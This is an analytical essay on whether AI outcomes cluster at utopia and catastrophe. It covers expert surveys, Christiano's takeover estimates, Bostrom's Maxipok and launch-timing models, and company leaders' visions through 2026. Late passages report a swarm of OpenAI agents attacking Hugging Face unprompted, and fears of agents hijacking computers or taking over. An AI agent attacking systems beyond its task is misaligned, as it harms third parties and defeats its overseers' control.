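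- 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.
- 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least 5% to "extremely bad".
- Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least 5% to "extremely good".

AI Impacts concluded that great hopes and serious fears usually occur in the same person, so the 2023 average did not come mainly from confident optimists and pessimists cancelling out. This finding is much weaker than the two-outcome view, because someone who gave 1% to each extreme and 98% to the middle outcomes would be among the 64%.

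The 2023 means also limit how many respondents could have held the two-outcome view. On average, respondents gave the two extremes a combined probability of 32%. If holding the view means giving them at least 90%, then at most about 36% of respondents could have held it (0.32 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.36), even if everyone else gave the extremes no probability. Many of the others gave them some, so the true share must be lower. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so anyone could count the exact number.

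Surveys that let each person choose only one answer don't show how likely that person thinks each outcome is. In October 2026, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers about the long-term effect of AI on humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected a fairly good or very good effect, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. These figures are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A respondent who thought utopia and extinction equally likely could not have said so.

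### Christiano's estimates

One person's forecast avoids the problem of averaging if it separates enough outcomes. In 2022 Soares produced a table of outcomes ranging from strong utopia to strong dystopia. In 2023 Christiano published probabilities for several kinds of bad outcome, because people kept asking him for the chance of "a really bad outcome" and the answer depended on what they meant.

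He gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover. He gave 20% to most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up" its future in the same period. These events overlap. The breakdown in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* makes it possible to divide them roughly into separate cases:

| Outcome | Probability |
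|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most humans survive the ten years | 11% |
| Most humans die for another reason, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in some other way | 15% |
| Humanity does not irreversibly damage its future | 54% |

Christiano's 46% includes a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of powerful AI arriving. The other 26 percentage points cover outcomes in which most humans are still alive at that point. One reader with similar estimates expected many people to live "pretty reasonable lives" in about half of the takeovers he imagined.

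The estimates do not show how good or bad the surviving futures would be. Another reader asked how Christiano would divide them, since a world like Orwell's *1984* is very different from one designed to produce as much torture as possible. The remaining 54% is just as broad, since it includes both near-best futures and any mediocre future that people could still improve.

A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* objected to treating every future as either good or irreversibly damaged, since one ruled by an immortal dictator might be neither.

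Christiano said his numbers had only "0.5 significant figures", and that he might give 33% on one day and 66% on another. They are also out of date. By September 2026, when he was on OpenAI's board, he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) later quoted him, in a personal capacity, as seeing a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Mother Jones describes the idea of an overthrow that soon as an outlier. These warnings concern the likelihood and timing of disaster, and give little indication of how good the future would be without one.

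### What the answers can show about Dichotomy

The five outcomes describe effects on humanity, whereas Dichotomy is about how much of the possible value in the universe humanity achieves. A future in which people flourish on Earth forever could count as "extremely good" in these surveys, even though it is almost worthless on a linear scale. Someone who accepted Dichotomy on that scale could therefore give most of their probability to the middle outcomes, if they thought nearly all of those futures had close to zero value. If value has a low ceiling, an "on balance good" future might already be near-best. The surveys therefore cannot show whether Dichotomy is true, or even whether researchers believe it.

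The survey answers are better evidence about whether researchers expect AI to turn out either wonderfully or terribly for people than about what they expect from superintelligence. Few respondents can have been confident in 2023 that AI would turn out one way or the other. But the question asked them to assume only that machines would surpass human workers, which is not the same as superintelligence. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Some of the probability respondents gave to outcomes between the two extremes may therefore belong to futures in which superintelligence arrives much later or not at all.

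The middle outcomes are not necessarily mild, either. Someone might choose "more or less neutral" for a future in which AI greatly benefits some people and harms others just as much. Because the question is about AI's overall impact, the same answer could also describe a terrible future that would have been just as terrible without AI.

The position of a peak depends partly on how the survey's designers define the categories. If they had divided "on balance good" into "slightly good" and "moderately good", and respondents had split their probability equally between the two, each would have received 14.5% in 2023. "Extremely good" would then have been the largest category, at 23%, and "more or less neutral" would have been another peak.

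It is also unclear how much weight these opinions deserve. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field, and that different wording can produce substantially different answers. In the 2023 survey, authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as other authors, but those who did were about as likely as other respondents to put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome at 5% or more. Portfolio adds that the fourth survey probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey. Publishing at those conferences is evidence of technical knowledge, but the long-run effects of AI also depend on politics and on what people value.

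*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel expects AI to be comparable by 2040 to a "technology of the century". This forecast is about how large AI's effects will be, and effects of that size could be good, bad or mixed.

To find out whether researchers believe in Dichotomy, surveyors would have to ask them what share of the best feasible future's value humanity is likely to achieve, and how their answer would change under different policies, because Dichotomy implies that two peaks would remain whatever people did. Respondents would first need to agree on a scale of value or state which one they were using.

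## How counting more than two outcomes changes decisions

If the futures that avoid catastrophe vary widely in quality, an action that makes humanity safer can still leave it worse off on balance.

### Bostrom's Maxipok rule

In 2013 Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule "Maxipok".

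The reasoning behind it goes back to *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars, and that ten billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling it would then lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom argued that reducing the risk of extinction still matters more than developing technology quickly, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, and that standard utilitarians should make risk reduction "priority number one, two, three and four".

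Bostrom's argument compares safety with speed. He assumed that future lives would be worth living but did not ask how much people today could improve them.

Maxipok follows most easily if the future is bimodal. Suppose every possible future has either less than 2% or more than 98% of the best one's value. Improving a future that would have been good anyway can then add at most 2 percentage points, whereas turning a bad future into a good one adds at least 96. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that the rule also requires people to be able to change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount, and differences within each peak to be very small compared with the distance between the peaks. If people could cut the risk by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even the small improvements possible within the upper peak might be worth more.

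The claim that all effects except extinction fade over time gives little support to Maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this claim would instead favour maximising the chance that some civilisation originating with humans survives, even one built by a misaligned AI. It would therefore give people no reason to work on alignment.

### Beckstead and trajectory changes

Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, agreed with Bostrom that what matters most about our actions is their effect on the distant future. But he denied that this makes existential risk the main concern, because people might also bring about trajectory changes. He pictured the world's trajectory as a set of graphs of wealth, happiness, knowledge and other things over time. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme kind of trajectory change, whereas MacAskill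 and Assadi use the term only for changes that affect how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

Some important events mainly speed up development rather than change its trajectory. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later. The US Constitution is more like a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and is now hard to amend. To matter on Bostrom's scale, a change would have to last far longer than the Constitution has.

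Beckstead objects to one step in Bostrom's argument. Bostrom infers that which action is best depends mainly on its effect on existential risk, because humanity's long-term potential matters most and some actions noticeably reduce that risk. This follows only if no other kind of action does as much for humanity's potential. Preventing extinction would clearly be better than improving social norms so that the future goes a millionth better, but people can usually only make extinction slightly less likely. If humanity will almost certainly survive, making the future a millionth better is worth about as much as cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million. Which of these to attempt depends on how difficult each is and how many people are already working on it.

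Beckstead thought this favoured broad strategies, such as improving education, science and political institutions. People can list specific threats and plan against each, but they can rarely predict which small changes will last. Nobody could have foreseen the lasting influence of Jesus's life, for example. The same unpredictability makes it hard to know that a broad strategy will make the future better, and Beckstead admitted that estimating the size of such effects seemed extremely challenging.

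In his reply, Bostrom warned against making the principle so weak that it meant only that people should do what is best, a result he described as "perfect sterility". But he accepted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the long-term outcome might vary with them. In that case people would need "a more complicated calculation".

### Calculating the effect of an action

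MacAskill and Assadi supply one. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript *x* marks the action under consideration, and *b* marks a baseline in which someone wastes the time or money they could have used. If catastrophe has a value of zero, then:

*gain = (Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)*

The first term, existential impact, is the gain from making catastrophe less likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the gain from improving the futures without a catastrophe. Under Maxipok, only changes in *P* matter.

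Their example is a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. In a second example, with invented numbers, several companies are developing superintelligence and a government proposes to merge them into one project. The merger would end the race and raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 85%. It would also concentrate power, lowering the expected value of a future without catastrophe from 0.6 to 0.5, where the best feasible future is worth 1.

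| | World government | Centralised AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | 0.99 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 0.85 |
| Value if humanity avoids it | 1.00 → 0.95 | 0.60 → 0.50 |
| Existential impact | +0.010 | +0.030 |
| Trajectory impact | −0.050 | −0.085 |
| **Net gain** | **−0.040** | **−0.055** |
| Expected value | 0.99 → 0.95 | 0.48 → 0.425 |

Maxipok recommends both the world government and the centralised project, but both make the future worse in expectation. The world government would be worth having only if it removed a risk of more than 5%. The centralised project would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe to more than 96%, or kept the value of surviving futures above about 0.565.

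These results depend on giving catastrophe a value of zero. If some catastrophes are worse than extinction, avoiding them is worth more. In the AI case, the centralised project would be the better choice if the average catastrophe were worth less than −1.1, which is slightly further below zero than the best feasible future is above it. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is likely to cause suffering on that scale could therefore accept every other number in the example and still support the merger.

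The formula also shows where there is most room for improvement. With *P* at 0.8 and *K* at 0.6, removing all risk of catastrophe would raise the expected value from 0.48 to 0.6, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 0.8. If *P* were only 0.2, removing all the risk would raise the expected value from 0.12 to 0.6, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it only to 0.2. People who think catastrophe very likely therefore have good reason to concentrate on preventing it, even if they reject Dichotomy. These calculations don't estimate how much of either improvement anyone could achieve.

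MacAskill and Assadi suggest several actions that work mainly through *K*. Governments could write international laws on digital minds and space that expire unless countries renew them, or temporarily ban anyone from claiming resources in space. They could also keep any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI. MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges" rather than existential risk alone. They define these as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Both cases in the table are well above that threshold, since the world government reduces expected value by about 4% and the centralised project by about 11%.

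### Jones on growth and extinction

Economists have modelled the trade-off between the benefits of AI and the risk of extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version, Jones, 2024) considers an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for every year it runs. The two possible outcomes are that everyone survives and enjoys the higher consumption for ever, or that everyone dies, which has a value of zero.

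Society should keep running the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk:

*v(c) = g/δ*

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. Americans today value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* starts at about 6. As people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and *v* rises.

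How fast *v* rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and *v* reaches 10 only after 40 years, when consumption has grown 55-fold and the cumulative risk of extinction is about one in three. If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit and *v* rises much faster, so society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk of extinction for a 57% rise in consumption. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5, and society should not run the AI at all.

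A second version of the model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
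| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies little more risk than 10% growth does, because wellbeing is already close to its limit. Longer lives justify far more risk because they directly offset the risk of death.

Adding an intermediate outcome could change these limits considerably. If γ is 2, growth is 10% and mortality doesn't change, the 4.9% limit implies that success is only about 5.2% better than life without the AI (1 ÷ 0.951 ≈ 1.052). Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 20% chance of a lasting future 10% worse than life without the AI, because a small group takes the gains and everyone else loses political power. The highest acceptable risk of extinction then falls from 4.9% to 2.1%. If the chance of this worse future is more than about 34%, society should not accept any risk of extinction.

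Intermediate outcomes can also make the gamble more attractive. If the bad outcome left everyone alive with half the wellbeing they would have had without AI, society could accept a 9.3% chance of it in the same case.

Jones names several omissions from the model, including society's options to invest in safety or delay using the AI until the risk falls. The model also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people do not see these as equally bad. Anyone who values future generations has a reason to consider the 10% chance of extinction worse, since humanity could still have a future after losing a tenth of its people.

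### The Dallas Fed chart

A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas brought the two-outcome picture into discussions of economic policy. Derr and Wynne (2025), in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, plotted US output per person since 1870 and added several scenarios up to 2050. In their central forecast, as described by Thornhill in *Who's right about AI*, AI raises the trend growth rate to 2.1% a year for ten years. Growth has averaged about 1.9% for 150 years, so Americans would end the decade only about 2% richer than they would have been otherwise.

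Two other lines show what might happen if machines surpass human intelligence and keep improving. Output per person rises almost vertically in "Singularity: Benign" and falls to zero in "Singularity: Extinction". Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objected that neither line comes from a model and that a central bank should not have published them. Drawing an extreme possibility without a model can be reasonable, but the lines are then not evidence of how likely either outcome is, or that no other outcome lies between them.

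The Dallas Fed chart includes moderate futures, but only for AI that stays well short of a singularity. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* counts four paths in all and calls the middle one realistic. If superintelligence arrives, the chart shows only abundance or extinction.

Output per person would also hide many intermediate outcomes. Suppose superintelligence makes average output ten times higher by 2050, but 1% of people receive 95% of it. The other 99% would then have, on average, about half of today's average income. The chart would still show a dramatic improvement. Someone choosing policies from the chart would see the benefit of making extinction less likely, but no benefit from sharing the gains or preventing a dictatorship.

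### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different conclusion from his own Maxipok principle because he considers only the interests of people who already exist. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than playing Russian roulette.

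In his simplest model, society either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, people live for another 40 years on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy when:

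*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This is true whenever the risk is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting might make the launch safer, so Bostrom also asks how long people should wait. If the initial risk is 50% and safety research cuts the remaining risk by 20% a year, his formula gives an optimal delay of about seven years, by which time the risk is just under 10%. Waiting longer would lose more lives to ordinary deaths than it would save. The optimal delay is longer if people care less about years far in the future, or if each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. It is usually shorter if life after superintelligence is much better than life now.

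In later versions, safety research progresses fastest just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, because they can then study it directly. The best plan is then often to reach that point quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A badly run pause could push development into secret military projects, or require a control system that made the world more totalitarian.

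The model goes partly beyond two outcomes by letting the quality of life after a successful launch differ from today's, but it gives success a single quality level rather than a range. The result depends mostly on the 1,400-year lifespan. Launching would increase quality-adjusted life expectancy even if it were certain to produce a permanent dictatorship, as long as a year under it was worth more than about 3% of a year today (40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.029). Before agreeing to this, most people would want to know whether they could get the longer lives without the dictatorship.

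Futures worse than death make a bigger difference. If failure meant living 1,400 years in a future as bad as the one after a successful launch would be good, the highest acceptable probability of failure would fall from 97% to about 49%. Technology that keeps people alive for centuries makes a good future better, but it also makes a terrible one worse.

Intermediate outcomes also provide a reason to wait, even if waiting would not reduce the risk of extinction. At the model's present death rate, about 12% of people now alive would die during a five-year delay. The delay would still be worthwhile for existing people on average if it made life after the launch about 13% better. Countries might use the time to agree on how to share power and wealth. However, the people who died during the delay would bear the loss and receive none of the benefit.

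In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that the risk in his model could be read as the expected fraction of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. Average life expectancy is the same either way. But on that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people would raise average life expectancy if the survivors lived for 1,400 years. A reader objected that hardly anyone outside a small and probably malevolent group would accept this. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that he introduced the later models partly because the simple one leaves out how benefits and harms are distributed.

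The 2026 paper is consistent with *Astronomical Waste*. In 2003 Bostrom already thought that people who care mainly about those now alive should weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Maxipok is for people who also count all possible future lives, a perspective the 2026 paper leaves for later work.

### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

The world government case shows that Maxipok sometimes gives the wrong answer, but Bostrom never claimed that it was always right. Cotton-Barratt argued in the 2026 forum discussion that a rule of thumb cannot be true or false, so people should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules they could realistically follow. He thought MacAskill and Assadi had shown that better actions sometimes exist, but not that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed Maxipok. However,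 he had earlier argued that other rules of thumb might be more effective than Maxipok even if something close to Dichotomy is true.

The numbers in the AI case illustrate his point. If the centralised project lowered the value of surviving futures to 0.57 instead of 0.5, it would be slightly better than the baseline, and following Maxipok would have been the right choice. Few people could estimate the value of the distant future that precisely. Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are also very uncertain, but at least everyone can agree that a lower probability is better.

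Another commenter thought that rival powers could coordinate more easily around Maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or decision-making methods should become permanent. People who try to improve the future in more specific ways may therefore be drawn towards "pivotal acts", drastic actions by which one party settles the future for everyone.

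This is a good argument for agreements to prevent extinction but a weaker one for Maxipok. Existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense includes some futures in which people survive, and rivals would disagree about which ones. An American official might consider permanent rule by the Chinese Communist Party an existential catastrophe, while a Chinese official might consider it an OK outcome. Some trajectory changes, however, require little agreement about values. Countries with opposing ideologies could both support a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, because each would fear the other claiming them first.

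People can also use Maxipok but make exceptions. One simple test is to make an exception when an action would reduce the value of surviving futures by a larger factor than it would increase the chance of reaching them. The centralised project multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.06 but divides the value of the future by 1.2, so it qualifies as an exception. When the two factors are close, errors in the estimates could easily reverse the result, and Maxipok may be as good a guide as any. The case for overriding it is much clearer when a small gain in safety would require giving one group permanent power over everyone else.

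## Company visions that keep the good outcome and omit the catastrophe

The leaders of AI companies have described the same two outcomes as Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Critics say that as AI became a business, these leaders kept describing the utopia but stopped mentioning the catastrophe. That criticism is fair for several essays from 2023 to 2025. But some of the same leaders had written about extinction earlier and did so again in 2026, so the criticism fits those essays better than it fits the companies.

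### Warnings from 2015 to 2023

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, wrote two blog posts about superhuman machine intelligence in 2015, the year he helped found the company. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called such intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear but less likely to kill everyone. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and repeated its argument that a machine could wipe people out without wishing them harm. He added that people might not be able to survive such a machine.

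Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman machines. Companies would regularly show officials what their systems could do. Past a certain point, they might have to work on computers disconnected from all networks and get human approval for each round of self-improvement. The first superhuman machine would have to avoid harming humanity, watch for rival machines without acting against them, and otherwise have no effect on the world. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build this. He thought such a machine could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but wrote that this "is not the default case". He particularly thanked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, for reading drafts.

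*Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) quotes Altman as saying that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" in the meantime. In the same interview, he said that if he were President Obama, he might spend $100 billion on safety research.

OpenAI still gave the two outcomes equal weight in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it promised abundance, faster growth and new scientific knowledge, but also wrote of "boundless downside and boundless upside" and pledged to act as if the risks were existential. It warned that a misaligned superintelligence, or an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence, could do grievous harm to the world.

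OpenAI also planned to release weaker systems first and learn from them, so that less would depend on getting a powerful system right on the first attempt. This was a response to Yudkowsky's premise that one event decides everything. OpenAI supported independent audits and suggested that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It also cited the cap on its investors' returns as a protection against recklessness, but gave up that cap when it reorganised in 2025.

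The Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. In this comparison, the promises are admirable, but the company making them is adding to the danger in the meantime. In May 2023 Altman joined other technologists in publicly warning that AI posed a "risk of extinction" on a par with pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, 2023, *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*).

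### Four ways to leave catastrophe out

A writer can leave catastrophe out of a vision of the future by not mentioning it, reducing it to a short condition such as "if we solve alignment", discussing it in a separate document, or warning instead about the danger of moving too slowly.

Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" (September 2024) comes closest to leaving out the catastrophe entirely. He predicted "massive prosperity" and thought superintelligence might arrive in a few thousand days. In a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he expected people to come to see fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics as commonplace. He wrote that deep learning works and that "we will solve the remaining problems". According to Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024), he did not try to answer the fear that a superintelligent AI could turn against its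 creators.

Altman did expect disruption to jobs, and he referred in general terms to challenges with very high stakes. heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports his warning that if computing power stays scarce, people might fight wars over AI and it might become a tool for the rich. This shortage was the most vivid danger in the new essay, whereas in 2015 he had feared a machine too powerful to control. To prevent the shortage, he proposed more chips and energy.

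Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, left out nearly as much in "Personal Superintelligence", a public letter from July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence was in sight and promised everyone a personal version that would help them pursue their own goals. He covered safety in two sentences, writing that superintelligence would raise new concerns, which he did not describe, and that Meta would need to be rigorous about them and careful about which systems it released openly.

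Altman returned to alignment in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), but only as a condition for the good outcome. He suggested that the best path might be to solve the alignment problem and then make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country. He defined solving alignment as being able to guarantee that AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and his example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling. He did not discuss how likely alignment was to fail, or what would happen if it did.

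Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when the default is that it won't be. The good outcome in Altman's essay depends on solving alignment in time. People can disagree widely about how likely that is, and Altman gave no probability. Readers therefore can't tell whether the essay describes roughly what he expected, as it would if he thought the chance was 95%, or only the better half of his forecast, as it would if he thought the chance was 50%.

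In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) openly made his vision conditional, describing a world with powerful AI in which "everything goes right". He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, which he called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and asked what they might achieve in five to ten years. His hopes included rapid progress against disease and, as a "dream scenario", 20% annual economic growth in the developing world. He wrote that an aligned AI would not want to harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks".

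He also said he usually wrote about risks because market forces would bring most of the benefits anyway, whereas people's choices could greatly change the risks. He did not want to sound like a propagandist for his own company or a prophet leading people to salvation, and he thought talk of uploaded minds and space exploration made the subject seem unreal. He made an exception because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people, who also need something to fight for.

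Amodei discusses the benefits and the risks of AI in separate essays. OpenAI has divided the subject similarly. Five months after *The Gentle Singularity*, it wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic. Companies also publish safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the extra safeguards the company will add as its models become more dangerous. Separating the topics is a reasonable way to organise a large subject, but many people who read a popular essay about curing disease will never read a safety policy.

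The investor Marc Andreessen warned about developing AI too slowly rather than about catastrophe. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023), he promised every child an endlessly patient AI tutor and every adult an AI assistant. The first risk he discussed was that AI will kill everyone, and he called this fear a category error. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people build and own, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He concluded that the greatest risk was that China, rather than the United States and its allies, would dominate AI.

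Andreessen argued against the catastrophe rather than omitting it, but his argument does not answer Bostrom's. Bostrom's argument requires only that a system choose effective means to some goal, whether or not it is alive, and the AI agents that attacked outside computers in 2026 were not alive.

In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published later in 2023, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths, which he called a form of murder. In Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence, any delay is a pure loss if the launch has no chance of killing everyone. If that chance is 10% and a year's delay would halve it, waiting saves more lives than it loses, because only about 2.5% of people in the model die each year.

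Elon Musk, who runs xAI, usually mentions both outcomes together. He has predicted a world with no shortage of goods or services and a "universal high income" for everyone. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI would end humanity at about 10% or 20%, but thought the probable benefits outweighed the danger. In an interview with Joe Rogan in February 2025, he gave a good outcome a probability of about 80% and annihilation 20%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between.

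| Document | Good future | Catastrophe | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's two posts, 2015 | Machines solve serious problems, and people may live for ever in computers | The main subject | Argued for, with proposals for regulation |
| OpenAI's plan, 2023 | Abundance and new knowledge | As prominent as the benefits | Argued for, with gradual release and audits |
| Andreessen's essay, 2023 | AI tutors and assistants, faster growth | Rejected as a category error | Less urgent than beating China |
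| "The Intelligence Age", 2024 | Prosperity, a space colony, all of physics | Absent | Assumed, since people will solve the remaining problems |
| Amodei's essay, 2024 | Far less disease and poverty | Left to other writing | An open condition |
| Altman's essay, 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | Absent | A condition, with little argument |
| Zuckerberg's letter, 2025 | A personal superintelligence for everyone | Absent | Two general sentences |
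| Musk's interviews, 2024 and 2025 | Plenty for all and a high income | A chance of 10–20% | Outweighed by the likely benefits |

Every document in the table that promises a good future also acknowledges some difficulty, but Altman's essays of 2024 and 2025 and Zuckerberg's letter leave out the possibility that superintelligence destroys humanity.

### The warnings of 2026

In January 2026, Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as a sequel to *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it was deeply unclear whether its institutions were mature enough to use it. The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) quotes him as saying that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023.

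According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei's essay first discussed AI systems that might "go rogue and overpower humanity" and then people who might misuse them. He proposed giving AI systems written principles to follow in training, monitoring them constantly, publishing the problems companies find, and starting legislation with rules on transparency. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought these remedies were a better reason to read the essay than its warnings.

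By September Amodei wanted the industry to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a very large disaster but not an existential one, since the damage would be less than 1% of a year's world output. He expected the possible damage to grow as systems became more powerful.

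In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying the weak models to learning human psychology from bacteria. In 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

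Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk endorsed the essay too, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Later in September, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about AI, the Associated Press reported.

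Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China. By then, the argument that going slowly was the greater danger came more from politicians than from the heads of the leading AI companies.

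In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully companies build AI and how well societies govern it, and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He called for laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

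TheZvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair, because a risk can depend heavily on people's choices and still be large after they have chosen well. If care reduced the chance of catastrophe from 50% to 10%, that care would matter enormously, but few people would call the remaining 10% very small.

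The total risk also depends on the least careful company. Suppose five companies build superintelligence, each with an independent chance of causing a catastrophe. If four of them reduce that chance to 0.1% but the fifth leaves it at 20%, the total is still slightly over 20%. Amodei proposes a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract better staff and customers, which pushes the others to copy them. He reports that rivals took an interest in Anthropic's practices once job candidates cited them as reasons for joining. TheZvi replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes the others to go faster.

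### Commercial interest, changed beliefs and audience

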